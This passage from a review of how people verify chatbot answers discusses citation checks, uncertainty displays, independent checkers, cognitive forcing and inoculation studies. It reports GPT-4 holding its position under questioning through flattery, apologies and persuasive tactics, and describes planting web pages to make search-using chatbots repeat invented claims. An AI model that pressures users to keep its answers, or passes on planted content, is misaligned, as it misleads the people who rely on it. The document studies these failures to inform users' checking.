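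The search method picks passages that resemble the answer, so it is good at finding text that confirms or contradicts a stated figure but poor at finding what the answer left out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using excerpts worked faster than people with the full text but missed more key information. They suggest sending people to the full document for more complex questions. In the herbal supplement case, someone who read the full text of the small trial might still not have learned about the larger trials that found no effect.

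All of these checks test whether an answer matches a document, so a wrong answer can pass if the document is wrong.

### Uncertainty in the whole answer or in its parts

Another approach is to show users where an answer is most likely to be wrong, so that they can aim their checks. The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues on medical questions was a good test of this because participants could open links and search the web as they worked. About 48 people saw answers with no uncertainty information. Similar numbers saw each of three displays:

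- The whole-answer display was a bar with one uncertainty score.
- The step-by-step display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The word-by-word display shaded words in red, with darker shades for words the model had been less sure of when it wrote them.

Participants who saw a step-by-step display did less outside checking because the display seemed to do the checking for them, even though it pointed to the doubtful parts of an answer. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they relied more on its own account of its uncertainty.

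That was a poor substitution, because the model had produced the uncertainty scores itself. Villavicencio and colleagues adjusted the scores with a published calibration method but did not select responses for the quality of their scores. They note that current methods often still produce overconfident scores when the answer is wrong. A low uncertainty score beside a false step may discourage people from doing the search that would expose the error.

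Shading individual words to show the AI's uncertainty raised agreement with the AI without reliably improving accuracy, so it probably led people to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. The shading may have made the unshaded words look safe, though the result doesn't show this directly. Uncertainty about a word can also be unrelated to truth. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" even though either word would make the same claim.

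The questions were hard enough that a quick search might not have answered them, so skipping the search may have done these participants little harm. Skipping it could do more harm when the claim is an everyday fact that people could check with one click.

### Looking for faults in the chatbot

Users can also test a chatbot in general before they depend on it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could talk to it freely and flag anything they found. They held 551 conversations, mostly about subjects related to their everyday use.

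People often failed to find the problems they had expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after the exercise than before, whether or not they had found a problem. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

A failed search for faults is some evidence that a system is sound, and that evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find any fault that existed. Participants held about two conversations each. If a fault appears in one conversation in ten, two conversations will miss it 81% of the time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has such a fault should lower that estimate only to about 45% after finding nothing.

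That reasoning can't explain why trust also rose among people who did find faults. Tolsdorf and colleagues think users treated the chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned, and judged it by surface cues such as how useful it seemed. The study compared ratings from before and after the conversations, so ordinary use might have had the same effect.

Some participants may have started out too suspicious of a chatbot that was good at the tasks they gave it, in which case the rise in their ratings brought their trust closer to its real reliability. But participants rated the chatbot as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they later accepted more of its right answers, more of its wrong ones, or both.

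Testing a chatbot is more informative if the user asks questions they can already answer, on the subject where they want help. If a chatbot is wrong about 20% of the time on a nurse's specialty, and she asks it ten questions she can mark herself, she has an 89% chance of seeing at least one error. She would learn roughly how far to trust it on that subject, but she would still have to check the answers she doesn't already know.

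## When the AI system influences the check

A nurse who tests a chatbot on questions she can already answer catches its errors because she learned the answers elsewhere. A check is less useful when whatever caused the chatbot's error also affects the checker. If a chatbot takes a wrong drug dose from a carelessly written web page, a second chatbot or a colleague who consults the same page will probably confirm the dose.

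A check is independent here if the cause of the error in the claim doesn't also make the checker more likely to miss it. An independent check can still be inaccurate. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether a chatbot's claim is true is independent of the chatbot but gives no information about the claim.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a checker passes 90% of true claims and, when it is independent, 20% of false ones. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on a user's belief:

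Odds after a pass = odds before × (share of true claims that pass ÷ share of false claims that pass)

A user who thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true starts with odds of 4 to 1. A pass from the independent checker multiplies those odds by 4.5, which gives 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

Now suppose three quarters of the chatbot's false claims come from pages that the checker also relies on. The checker passes all of those and 20% of the rest, so 80% of false claims pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.125. If the chatbot and the checker both serve the same seller of herbal supplements, false claims about the supplements may pass as often as true ones, in which case a pass should not change a reader's confidence in the claim.

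| Checker | False claims that pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 80% | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% | Belief after a fail, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 95% | 82% | 33% |
| Shares most sources with the chatbot | 80% | 82% | 53% | 67% |
| Shares the chatbot's motive | 90% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Users can't tell which of the two checkers they have, and someone who mistakes the second for the first will be 95% sure of claims that are true only 82% of the time. Passing a second, independent check would raise belief from 95% to about 99%, but asking three more chatbots that read the same page adds almost nothing to the first one's check.

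### Questioning the chatbot itself

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. This is also one of the least independent checks, because the same model writes the reply from a conversation that already contains its first answer.

Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of what happened when professionals tried it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in the replies. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh's 72 are those who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so the larger figure may be everyone who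 took part.)

When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 kept it and added supporting statistics. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort and transparency, but did not change its conclusion. After still more questions, its replies combined claims of credibility, further argument and friendly "we" language. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user had provided no financial data.

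An apology followed by new calculations looks like the result of a fresh analysis, so a consultant could easily conclude that the answer had passed the check. The transcripts show that challenges and tactics occurred together, but they don't show what GPT-4 would have written to a consultant who hadn't challenged it. Longer conversations also give GPT-4 more chances to use tactics of every kind. And the transcripts record what the consultants typed, which is weak evidence of what they ended up believing.

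The classification is also debatable, because the researchers counted visible calculations as an appeal to credibility, and someone who asks for a justification presumably wants to see them. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that a model told to validate its answer does what a person would do. He also doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and points out that the model dates from 2023.

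A chatbot ought to stand by its answer when it is right, so his first objection leads to a comparison of how often it defends right answers and how often it defends wrong ones. Users need this comparison to judge how much weight to give a defence. If a chatbot defends 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, a user who was 80% sure of an answer should be about 82% sure after the chatbot defends it. An experiment could measure both rates by planting right and wrong answers and having people challenge them with the same script.

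A chatbot that gives way when challenged is not much more informative than one that stands firm. A user who says "I think that's wrong" may get a retraction whether or not the claim was wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), one of several works on users arguing models out of their positions, treats robustness to such pressure and openness to correction as separate abilities.

Asking the same chatbot more questions can still help if this draws out something it didn't produce to support its answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, ChatGPT gave one participant two different dates for Tesla's first car.

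The consulting researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and suggest that companies run "judge agents", separate AI systems whose only task is to criticise another system's output. A judge agent has not already given an answer in the conversation, but if it runs on the same model as the system it criticises, it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Asking another model

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a large early test of AI as a fact-checker. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said which headlines they believed, and others said which they would share. Within each group, some saw no fact checks, some saw ChatGPT's comment under every headline, some could click to see it, and some saw fact checks written by a person. The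 comments came from ChatGPT 3.5, which gave these verdicts:

| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every ChatGPT comment than among people who saw none. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9, so the safe conclusion is that the comments didn't help.

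Most of the estimated fall comes from six headlines. Belief dropped by 12.8 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9.1 points for the two false ones it was unsure about. Weighted by the number of headlines, these changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The 18 correct "false" verdicts produced no reliable drop in belief to offset these changes.

Participants could have used ChatGPT's verdicts to judge the headlines more accurately than they did. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, and 13 of those were true, so a reader who believed everything except the headlines it called false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. But participants had no way to know that the unsure headlines were mostly true, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT recognised more of the false headlines because they were older,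 and they call the difficulty with recent events the "breaking news problem".

The human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. The comparison with the AI fact checks was uneven, though, because the human ones were always right, opened with a plain verdict and described the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected the human fact-check group's data about a year later, so participants were not randomly assigned between that group and the others.

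Current chatbots can search the web, which should ease the breaking news problem. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two studies that tested chatbots based on GPT-5.1 with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated their trust in the headline again. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones. Both also had instructions to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

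The chatbots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

So a better checker does change the result. Take the lowest accuracy in each range, count every miss as a flatly wrong verdict and apply the first study's changes. The gap in trust between true and false headlines still widens by about 1.1 points. (The studies had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from people doing what they thought the researchers expected.)

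The improvement since 2023 comes mostly from more accurate checkers, and people were not much better at noticing when a check was wrong. When a chatbot labeled a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Participants were more resistant when a chatbot labeled a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose.

He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, the same kind of site that the chatbots consulted, so some of the chatbots' correct verdicts probably mean that they found an answer a person had already worked out. *Beyond Belief* (2026) raises a similar doubt about smaller models working from memory. Three of them rated credible news above false claims from fact-checking sites on every topic, but probably did so partly by recognising known claims rather than by reasoning. Neither study shows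 how well a chatbot judges a rumour that no journalist has looked into yet.

Users of the social network X often ask chatbots about such rumours. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count covering February to September 2025, when people writing in English asked Grok or Perplexity to check something about 1.56 million times. On 188 posts, Grok-3's verdicts matched those of a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the professionals matched each other (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) gives a figure of about 54% without that comparison, which makes Grok look worse than it may be. Unlike the headlines used in experiments, many posts on X evidently have no verdict that everyone accepts.

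The posts people ask Grok about also overlap little with those that get Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. So for many of these posts, Grok's answer may be the only fact-check a reader sees.

People also tend to pick a checker that agrees with them. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. A checker with the user's own politics may well share the user's mistakes. This preference did little harm in the experiment because both chatbots were usually right. But trust also shifted when people used the other side's chatbot, so an inaccurate, slanted checker could probably mislead people on either side.

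### Planted evidence

A chatbot that searches the web depends on what other people have put there. In the BBC article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain explains how he took 20 minutes to get both systems to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he put a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website.

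Gizmodo notes that the page had hardly any competition because almost nobody had ever searched for the subject. *AI-чатботи легко обманути* ("AI chatbots are easy to fool"), from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, adds that chatbots searching in real time sometimes rely on a single web page or social media post. After the BBC's report, Google changed its spam rules to prohibit attempts to manipulate AI answers, but researchers then got its system to accept other invented facts.

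Manipulation may work even on subjects that are already well covered online. Marketplace, an American radio programme, reports that a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Many pages about deodorant already exist, and the companies that sell it have good reason to want ChatGPT to recommend their own brands. 24tv.ua reports that similar manipulation works on medical advice and financial recommendations.

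The usual checks work poorly here. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's claim about hot dogs and asks Google gets the same answer, because both rely on the same page. Opening the source doesn't expose the lie either, since the page is real and supports the claim. The user would have to ask who wrote the page and whether anyone without a stake, such as the contest's organisers, reports the same thing. A second page helps only if its author didn't copy the first.

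These cases prove that planting pages can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Journalists and researchers publish the attempts that succeed, and the people they describe chose easy or convenient targets. Planted pages could affect a tiny share of everyday answers overall but a high share of those about particular products or obscure treatments, where a seller has a motive and few other people write about the subject.

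### Checks that helped

In their studies, He and colleagues let the chatbots search only a fixed list of news outlets. They did this to give the chatbots a political slant, but the list would also have kept out personal websites. The list and the human fact checks gave even a slanted chatbot fairly good material to work with.

More surprisingly, the corrective conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiments worked even though the second chatbot ran on the same model as the one that had misled people. The first chatbot had misled them because of its instructions, which the second didn't share. A second copy of a model can therefore be a good check on a hidden aim, as long as whoever set the aim doesn't control both copies, but it would be a poor check on an error from the model's training.

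Little evidence exists on how long such corrections last. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) caution in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that studies of AI corrections mostly measure short-term changes in attitude.

Another way to protect a check is to have the checker judge the question before seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing human and AI judgements from their ten datasets, including DeVerna and colleagues' headlines. The procedure beat AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

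The separate judgements helped mostly by removing people's reluctance to accept the AI's right answers, not by catching more of its errors. The tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, and 53% of the time when the reverse was true. These rates give a d′ of about 0.48, barely above the 0.43 for people taking advice, who adopted the AI's right answers only 34% of the time.

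A truly independent check is also hard to get. The tiebreakers had no contact with the AI, yet they made the same mistake 53% of the time. Some skin lesions and fake reviews fool both people and machines, so even a second opinion from someone who had no contact with the AI can share its errors.

The procedure therefore suits AI systems that are usually right. Compared with advice, it did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. If those figures held for other systems, the advantage would disappear once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. The AI systems in these datasets were right 77% of the time. The procedure also takes more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the task.

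## Thinking first and training in advance

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer provides an independent check. Someone using a chatbot alone can imitate this by writing down an answer before asking. Other protections consist of lessons about AI systems or misleading arguments, which people take before they see any claim. Neither approach gives users new information about the AI's answer, so both depend on what users already know and how hard they are willing to think.

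### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing takes three main forms. A system can require users to give their own answer before it shows its advice, make them wait for the advice, or hide it until they ask. Each design interrupts the habit of accepting an answer as soon as one reads it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the method to AI advice in an experiment on nutrition decisions. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such designs. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Even if a system makes people type an answer or wait 30 seconds, those who dislike the effort can type a guess without thinking.

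Hiding the advice until users ask for it is probably the weakest way to make them think first, because someone who asks already wants an answer. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot themselves and still accepted most of its wrong answers.

### What a first answer is worth

A first answer is useful mainly when it disagrees with the AI's. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right a share a of the time, the AI is right a share p of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

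Chance that the AI is right = p × (1 − a) ÷ [p × (1 − a) + a × (1 − p)]

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants were right 55% of the time before getting any help, and the AI was right 75% of the time. At these rates, the AI would be right in 71% of disagreements, so participants would usually do better to accept its answer. If a nurse were right 80% of the time on her own specialty, the AI would be right in 43% of their disagreements, so she should usually keep her own answer.

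Users can also use disagreements to decide which answers to check. The nurse would disagree with the AI on 35% of questions, and those would contain 80% of its errors. Recchia and colleagues' participants would disagree with it on about 48% of questions, and those would contain only 55% of its errors. For them, checking the disagreements would be little better than checking at random.

Recchia and colleagues found signs of this dependence on knowledge when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. This suggests that many successful participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works less well as models improve, because people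 know fewer things that the model doesn't.

People who commit to a first answer may also be reluctant to abandon it, as people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were. Requiring a first answer could therefore increase underreliance.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implicit answer

Cognitive forcing can also change the form of the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Everyone answered first without help, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random. Accurate answers earned a bonus.

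The first group saw only the advice. The second also saw a disclaimer about relying on it, and the third saw the advice with highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. The fourth got an "implicit answer", advice that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

The three protections reduced overreliance, but generally by making people follow less advice of any kind, including helpful advice. The implicit answer made people better on both tasks at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad, but it took them significantly more time. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the system.

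Only the disclaimer made reliance more appropriate, and only on the logic questions. This result is better than Kiyak and colleagues' trial of a disclaimer with medical students would suggest. But it is one success in six comparisons (three protections on two tasks), and each group of about 100 people gave only about 200 answers to the logic questions, so the result needs to be replicated.

The trial can't show whether answering first helps, because all four groups did it. Bo and colleagues required a first answer to keep people engaged, and they argue that experiments without one can produce artificially high overreliance. If so, the group with plain advice already had some protection, which left less overreliance for the other designs to reduce.

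People also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. Feeling surer may therefore be a misleading test of whether to accept an answer.

### Arguments for both answers

A user who has read a chatbot's answer may notice only the evidence that supports it. Recchia and colleagues tried to prevent this by having half of their participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. Everyone then questioned the AI, a version of GPT-3.5, before giving a final answer. Each person answered four questions, and the AI's own answer was right on exactly three. Participants knew the AI was usually, but not always, right.

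Questioning the AI raised people's accuracy from 56% to about 70%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

An exploratory analysis found that the arguments did help when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the AI was right, but there may have been a small one. In a simple comparison of proportions, a p-value that low requires the group with arguments to give at least 22 more right answers than the other group on the 96 questions per group where the AI was wrong. Across all questions, it was ahead by only about 15 right answers, so it probably gave a few more wrong answers than the other group when the AI was right.

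The arguments also made people move less towards the AI's answer, and the study found no reliable sign that this effect was stronger when the AI was wrong. As a result, people's stated probabilities were less accurate. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues explain that the group without arguments deferred more confidently to a system that was usually right.

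Across both groups, people gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions on which the AI's answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they had gotten the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation, so the user didn't have to catch an error. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

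Their second study gave people far more time, paying 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI tools. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. When the answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction.

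Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. The study had 90% power to detect a gain of about four correct answers out of 48 questions, so it would probably have found a substantial benefit if there were one. Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

The freelancers each spent around 16 hours thinking first and checking afterwards, and ended up about as accurate as someone who had accepted every answer. The researchers had written or reworded the specialist questions so that a search would not turn up the answer directly, which made them much harder to check than an everyday claim about table salt.

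### A three-minute lesson

In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) tested whether people can learn the habit quickly. In May 2025, the study randomly assigned 151 Americans to one of two three-minute lessons. One lesson taught 76 people to reason for themselves before relying on AI and to confirm important information through an independent source, with a short module on each of five principles. The other taught 75 people about software updates, passwords, backups, network security and the signs of phishing (fraud by fake messages). Everyone then took the same 18-question quiz.

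| Principle | Questions | Right answers after the AI lesson | Right answers after the other lesson | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 8 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 0.17 |
| Integrity | 5 | 54.4% | 43.4% | 0.001 |
| Judgment | 3 | 84.7% | 76.0% | 0.064 |
| Ethical responsibility | 1 | 52.0% | 36.0% | 0.046 |
| Transparency | 1 | 84.2% | 81.3% | 0.64 |
| Whole quiz | 18 | 65.3% | 57.4% | 0.0017 |

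The overall difference is 7.87 percentage points, or 0.52 standard deviations. Its precision follows from the reported t-statistic of 3.19, which is the difference divided by its standard error:

Standard error = 7.87 ÷ 3.19 = 2.47 percentage points

95% interval = 7.87 ± 1.98 × 2.47 = 3.0 to 12.8 percentage points

This is a gain of about 1.4 right answers on an 18-question quiz, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3. Some effect on the quiz is therefore very likely, but it could be small.

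The results for the separate principles are weaker. Only integrity meets the stricter significance threshold of 0.01 needed when running five tests. The 44% increase in ethical-decision scores highlighted in the paper's conclusion is a 16-point difference on a single question. The paper also reports that people who took the AI lesson were "significantly less likely" to favour monitoring employees' emails, but the difference, 17 of 76 people compared with 24 of 75 in the comparison group, is not statistically significant (p-value of about 0.18).

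The integrity questions are the closest to checking a chatbot's claim. Participants saw a statement with an image of a source. In one example, the statement said that an organisation publishes an annual list of 50 women in AI ethics, but the source said that the list has 100. The lesson raised the average score by about half a question out of five. This suggests that people read the source more carefully, at least for a few minutes. But the source was already on the screen, so the questions did not test whether people would look for it themselves.

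People could also score well on much of the quiz by repeating the lesson. The lesson told them to verify a sender through a different channel, and this was the best response in all three email questions. Someone who checked every email would have scored full marks on these questions, because none of them included a routine message that was safe to answer at once. An office worker who followed "verify always" literally would lose a lot of time.

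Two of the eight statements in the awareness questions were true, one about the launch of the Hubble telescope and one about the last episode of *Friends*. The lesson lowered the score on the Hubble statement by 2.3 points and raised the score on the *Friends* statement by 11.1. If accepting a true statement counted as correct, there is no sign that the lesson made people reject true statements, but two questions are far too few to rule it out.

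Nobody in the trial talked to a chatbot. Aydin acknowledges that the quiz measured intended actions straight after the lesson, but still recommends that AI companies replace their generic warnings with the phrase "Think First, Verify Always". The trial gives little support for this recommendation, because it tested a lesson, not a line of text in a chat window. Users could soon overlook the new phrase as easily as the old warnings.

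### Training against a chatbot that persuades

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave training a harder test by having people interact with a persuasive chatbot afterwards. Their tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes. The user plays the part of a language model being trained, first predicting the next word, then imitating sample answers, and finally choosing the response that earns the higher reward. Some examples show how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

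Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first asked for donations to the charity Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, without a specific cause. The third helped participants book a hotel and prioritized certain "featured" hotels. Participants knew that the situations were simulated and that they would not lose real money.

| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic | Difference |
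|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) | −6.7 points |
| Request for money without a cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) | −6.2 points |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | −15.3 points |
| All three | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) | −11.2 points |

LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% interval 4% to 65%) after adjustment for background factors such as earlier trust in AI. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.045), and it was not significant in any of the three scenarios alone. The raw difference of 11.2 points slightly overstates the tutorial's effect, because more of the people who took it happened to get the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, which persuaded few people in either group. Comparing people within each scenario gives a reduction of about nine points.

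The tutorial reduced payments to the charity about as often as payments to the dishonest chatbot. If giving to the charity counts as accepting a sound claim and paying the other chatbot as accepting a bad one, d′ was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after LLMimic. The criterion moved from −0.12 to 0.07. In other words, people became more reluctant to pay but no better at choosing whom to pay. (The comparison is imperfect, since a person can have good reasons to refuse an honest charity.)

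Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance, but they find it encouraging that, among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the dishonest chatbot. Looking only at payers can mislead, because the tutorial may have changed who paid. If everyone who refused counts as paying nothing, the average payment to the charity rose from about $47 to $50, and the average payment to the dishonest chatbot fell from about $20 to $11. We would expect this pattern if the tutorial helped people tell the two apart. However, only 11 people in each group paid the dishonest chatbot, and chance could easily explain the difference.

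They also report that people who took the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. But that rating came from a question about whether participants had enough information to make an informed decision, and a person could answer yes after a one-sided sales pitch.

It is unclear how the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge about AI, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, so lower trust doesn't explain the difference either. Perhaps the examples of manipulation made people more wary in the next conversation, in which case a single warning might have worked as well.

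### Inoculation

Inoculation dates from the early 1960s, when the psychologist William McGuire found that people were better at resisting a strong attack on a belief if they had first seen weakened arguments against it than if they had only read material supporting it. Researchers compare the method to a vaccine because the weakened arguments give people practice at resisting stronger ones.

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, used a chatbot to give people this practice. Their system, MindFort, worked through four subjects, which were exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. For each subject, participants went through five steps:

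1. They rated how certain they were of a true statement, on a 15-point scale.
2. They prepared in one of three ways, or had no preparation. They read an essay supporting the statement, wrote a rebuttal of four misconceptions, or debated the misconceptions with a chatbot that first took the opposing side and then guided them to refute it.
3. They rated their certainty again.
4. They read a persuasive five-paragraph essay against the statement, with citations that did not support its claims.
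5. They rated their certainty a third time.

Each person experienced all four conditions, one per subject. The analysis covered 61 people, and the table gives the average changes in certainty.

| Preparation | During preparation | After the attack | From first rating to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
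| Chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

After the attack, certainty fell much less with the chatbot than without preparation (p = 0.001), but the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. A test across all four conditions was not significant (p = 0.09). A model that allowed for differences between people and subjects estimated that the chatbot reduced the fall by only 0.32 points, from 1.72 to 1.40, a difference that chance could easily explain.

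The table's columns also don't all cover the same people. If they did, the first two changes in each row would add up to the third, but for the chatbot they add up to a fall of 0.26, while the reported fall is 1.35. The likely reason is that Szabó and colleagues removed outliers, defined by their distance from the middle half of the values. If most people's ratings hardly moved after the chatbot debate, even a moderate fall would count as an outlier, and removing it would make the chatbot look more protective. Judged by the change from first rating to last, the plain supportive essay did best, though the differences between pairs of conditions were not significant.

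Even a clear benefit would have supported only a narrow conclusion. The attack repeated four misconceptions that participants had just refuted, so it did not test whether the skill carries over to a new argument. It was also a fixed essay, whereas a manipulative chatbot can try another argument when the first fails. Finally, every belief in the experiment was true, but inoculation strengthens whatever belief it defends, so someone with a false belief might use the same preparation to resist a correction.

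A broader approach is to inoculate people against AI as a source, which would cover every subject at once. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared an inoculation message with a simple disclaimer and with debunking false content afterwards. Blanchard and colleagues report that the inoculation message lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific falsehoods.

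This may be because people judge a source and a claim separately. Someone may agree that AI systems are unreliable but still reason from a plausible AI-generated account of why a product is unsafe, because it fits what they know. Debunking addresses the claim, but someone has to know which claims need debunking. The general message was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

### After the lesson or the help ends

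The tests of the three-minute lesson, LLMimic and MindFort were all in the same session as the training, so they can't show whether any benefit lasts until the following week. Szabó and colleagues note that resistance from inoculation is typically stronger after a delay, so testing immediately may have hidden some of its benefit.

In *Beyond AI*, a small study in Munich, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of AI help lasted after people lost access to it. They had 31 people rate the credibility of nine real social media posts about climate change, from −5 to +5. Participants rated three posts alone, three with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the last three alone again. The AI models provided credibility ratings and explanations, and participants could ask them questions. The average rating was −1.20 at first, −2.29 with the AI's help and −1.98 after it ended, so about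 70% of the drop remained. Participants also still referred to evidence in their written reasons more often than at the start.

The study had no group that rated all nine posts without help, so practice alone might have lowered the later ratings. The posts also differed between the three stages, and the last three may have been less believable. The later ratings were made during the same experiment, so they are weak evidence of a lasting habit.

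Every post paired a scientific map from a credible institution with a misleading headline. The headline justified a lower rating, but the single score doesn't show whether participants had also come to doubt the map. Because no headline was accurate, someone who had learned to distrust every climate post would have shown the same improvement. Liu and colleagues recognise this and do not treat the increased scepticism as better calibration.
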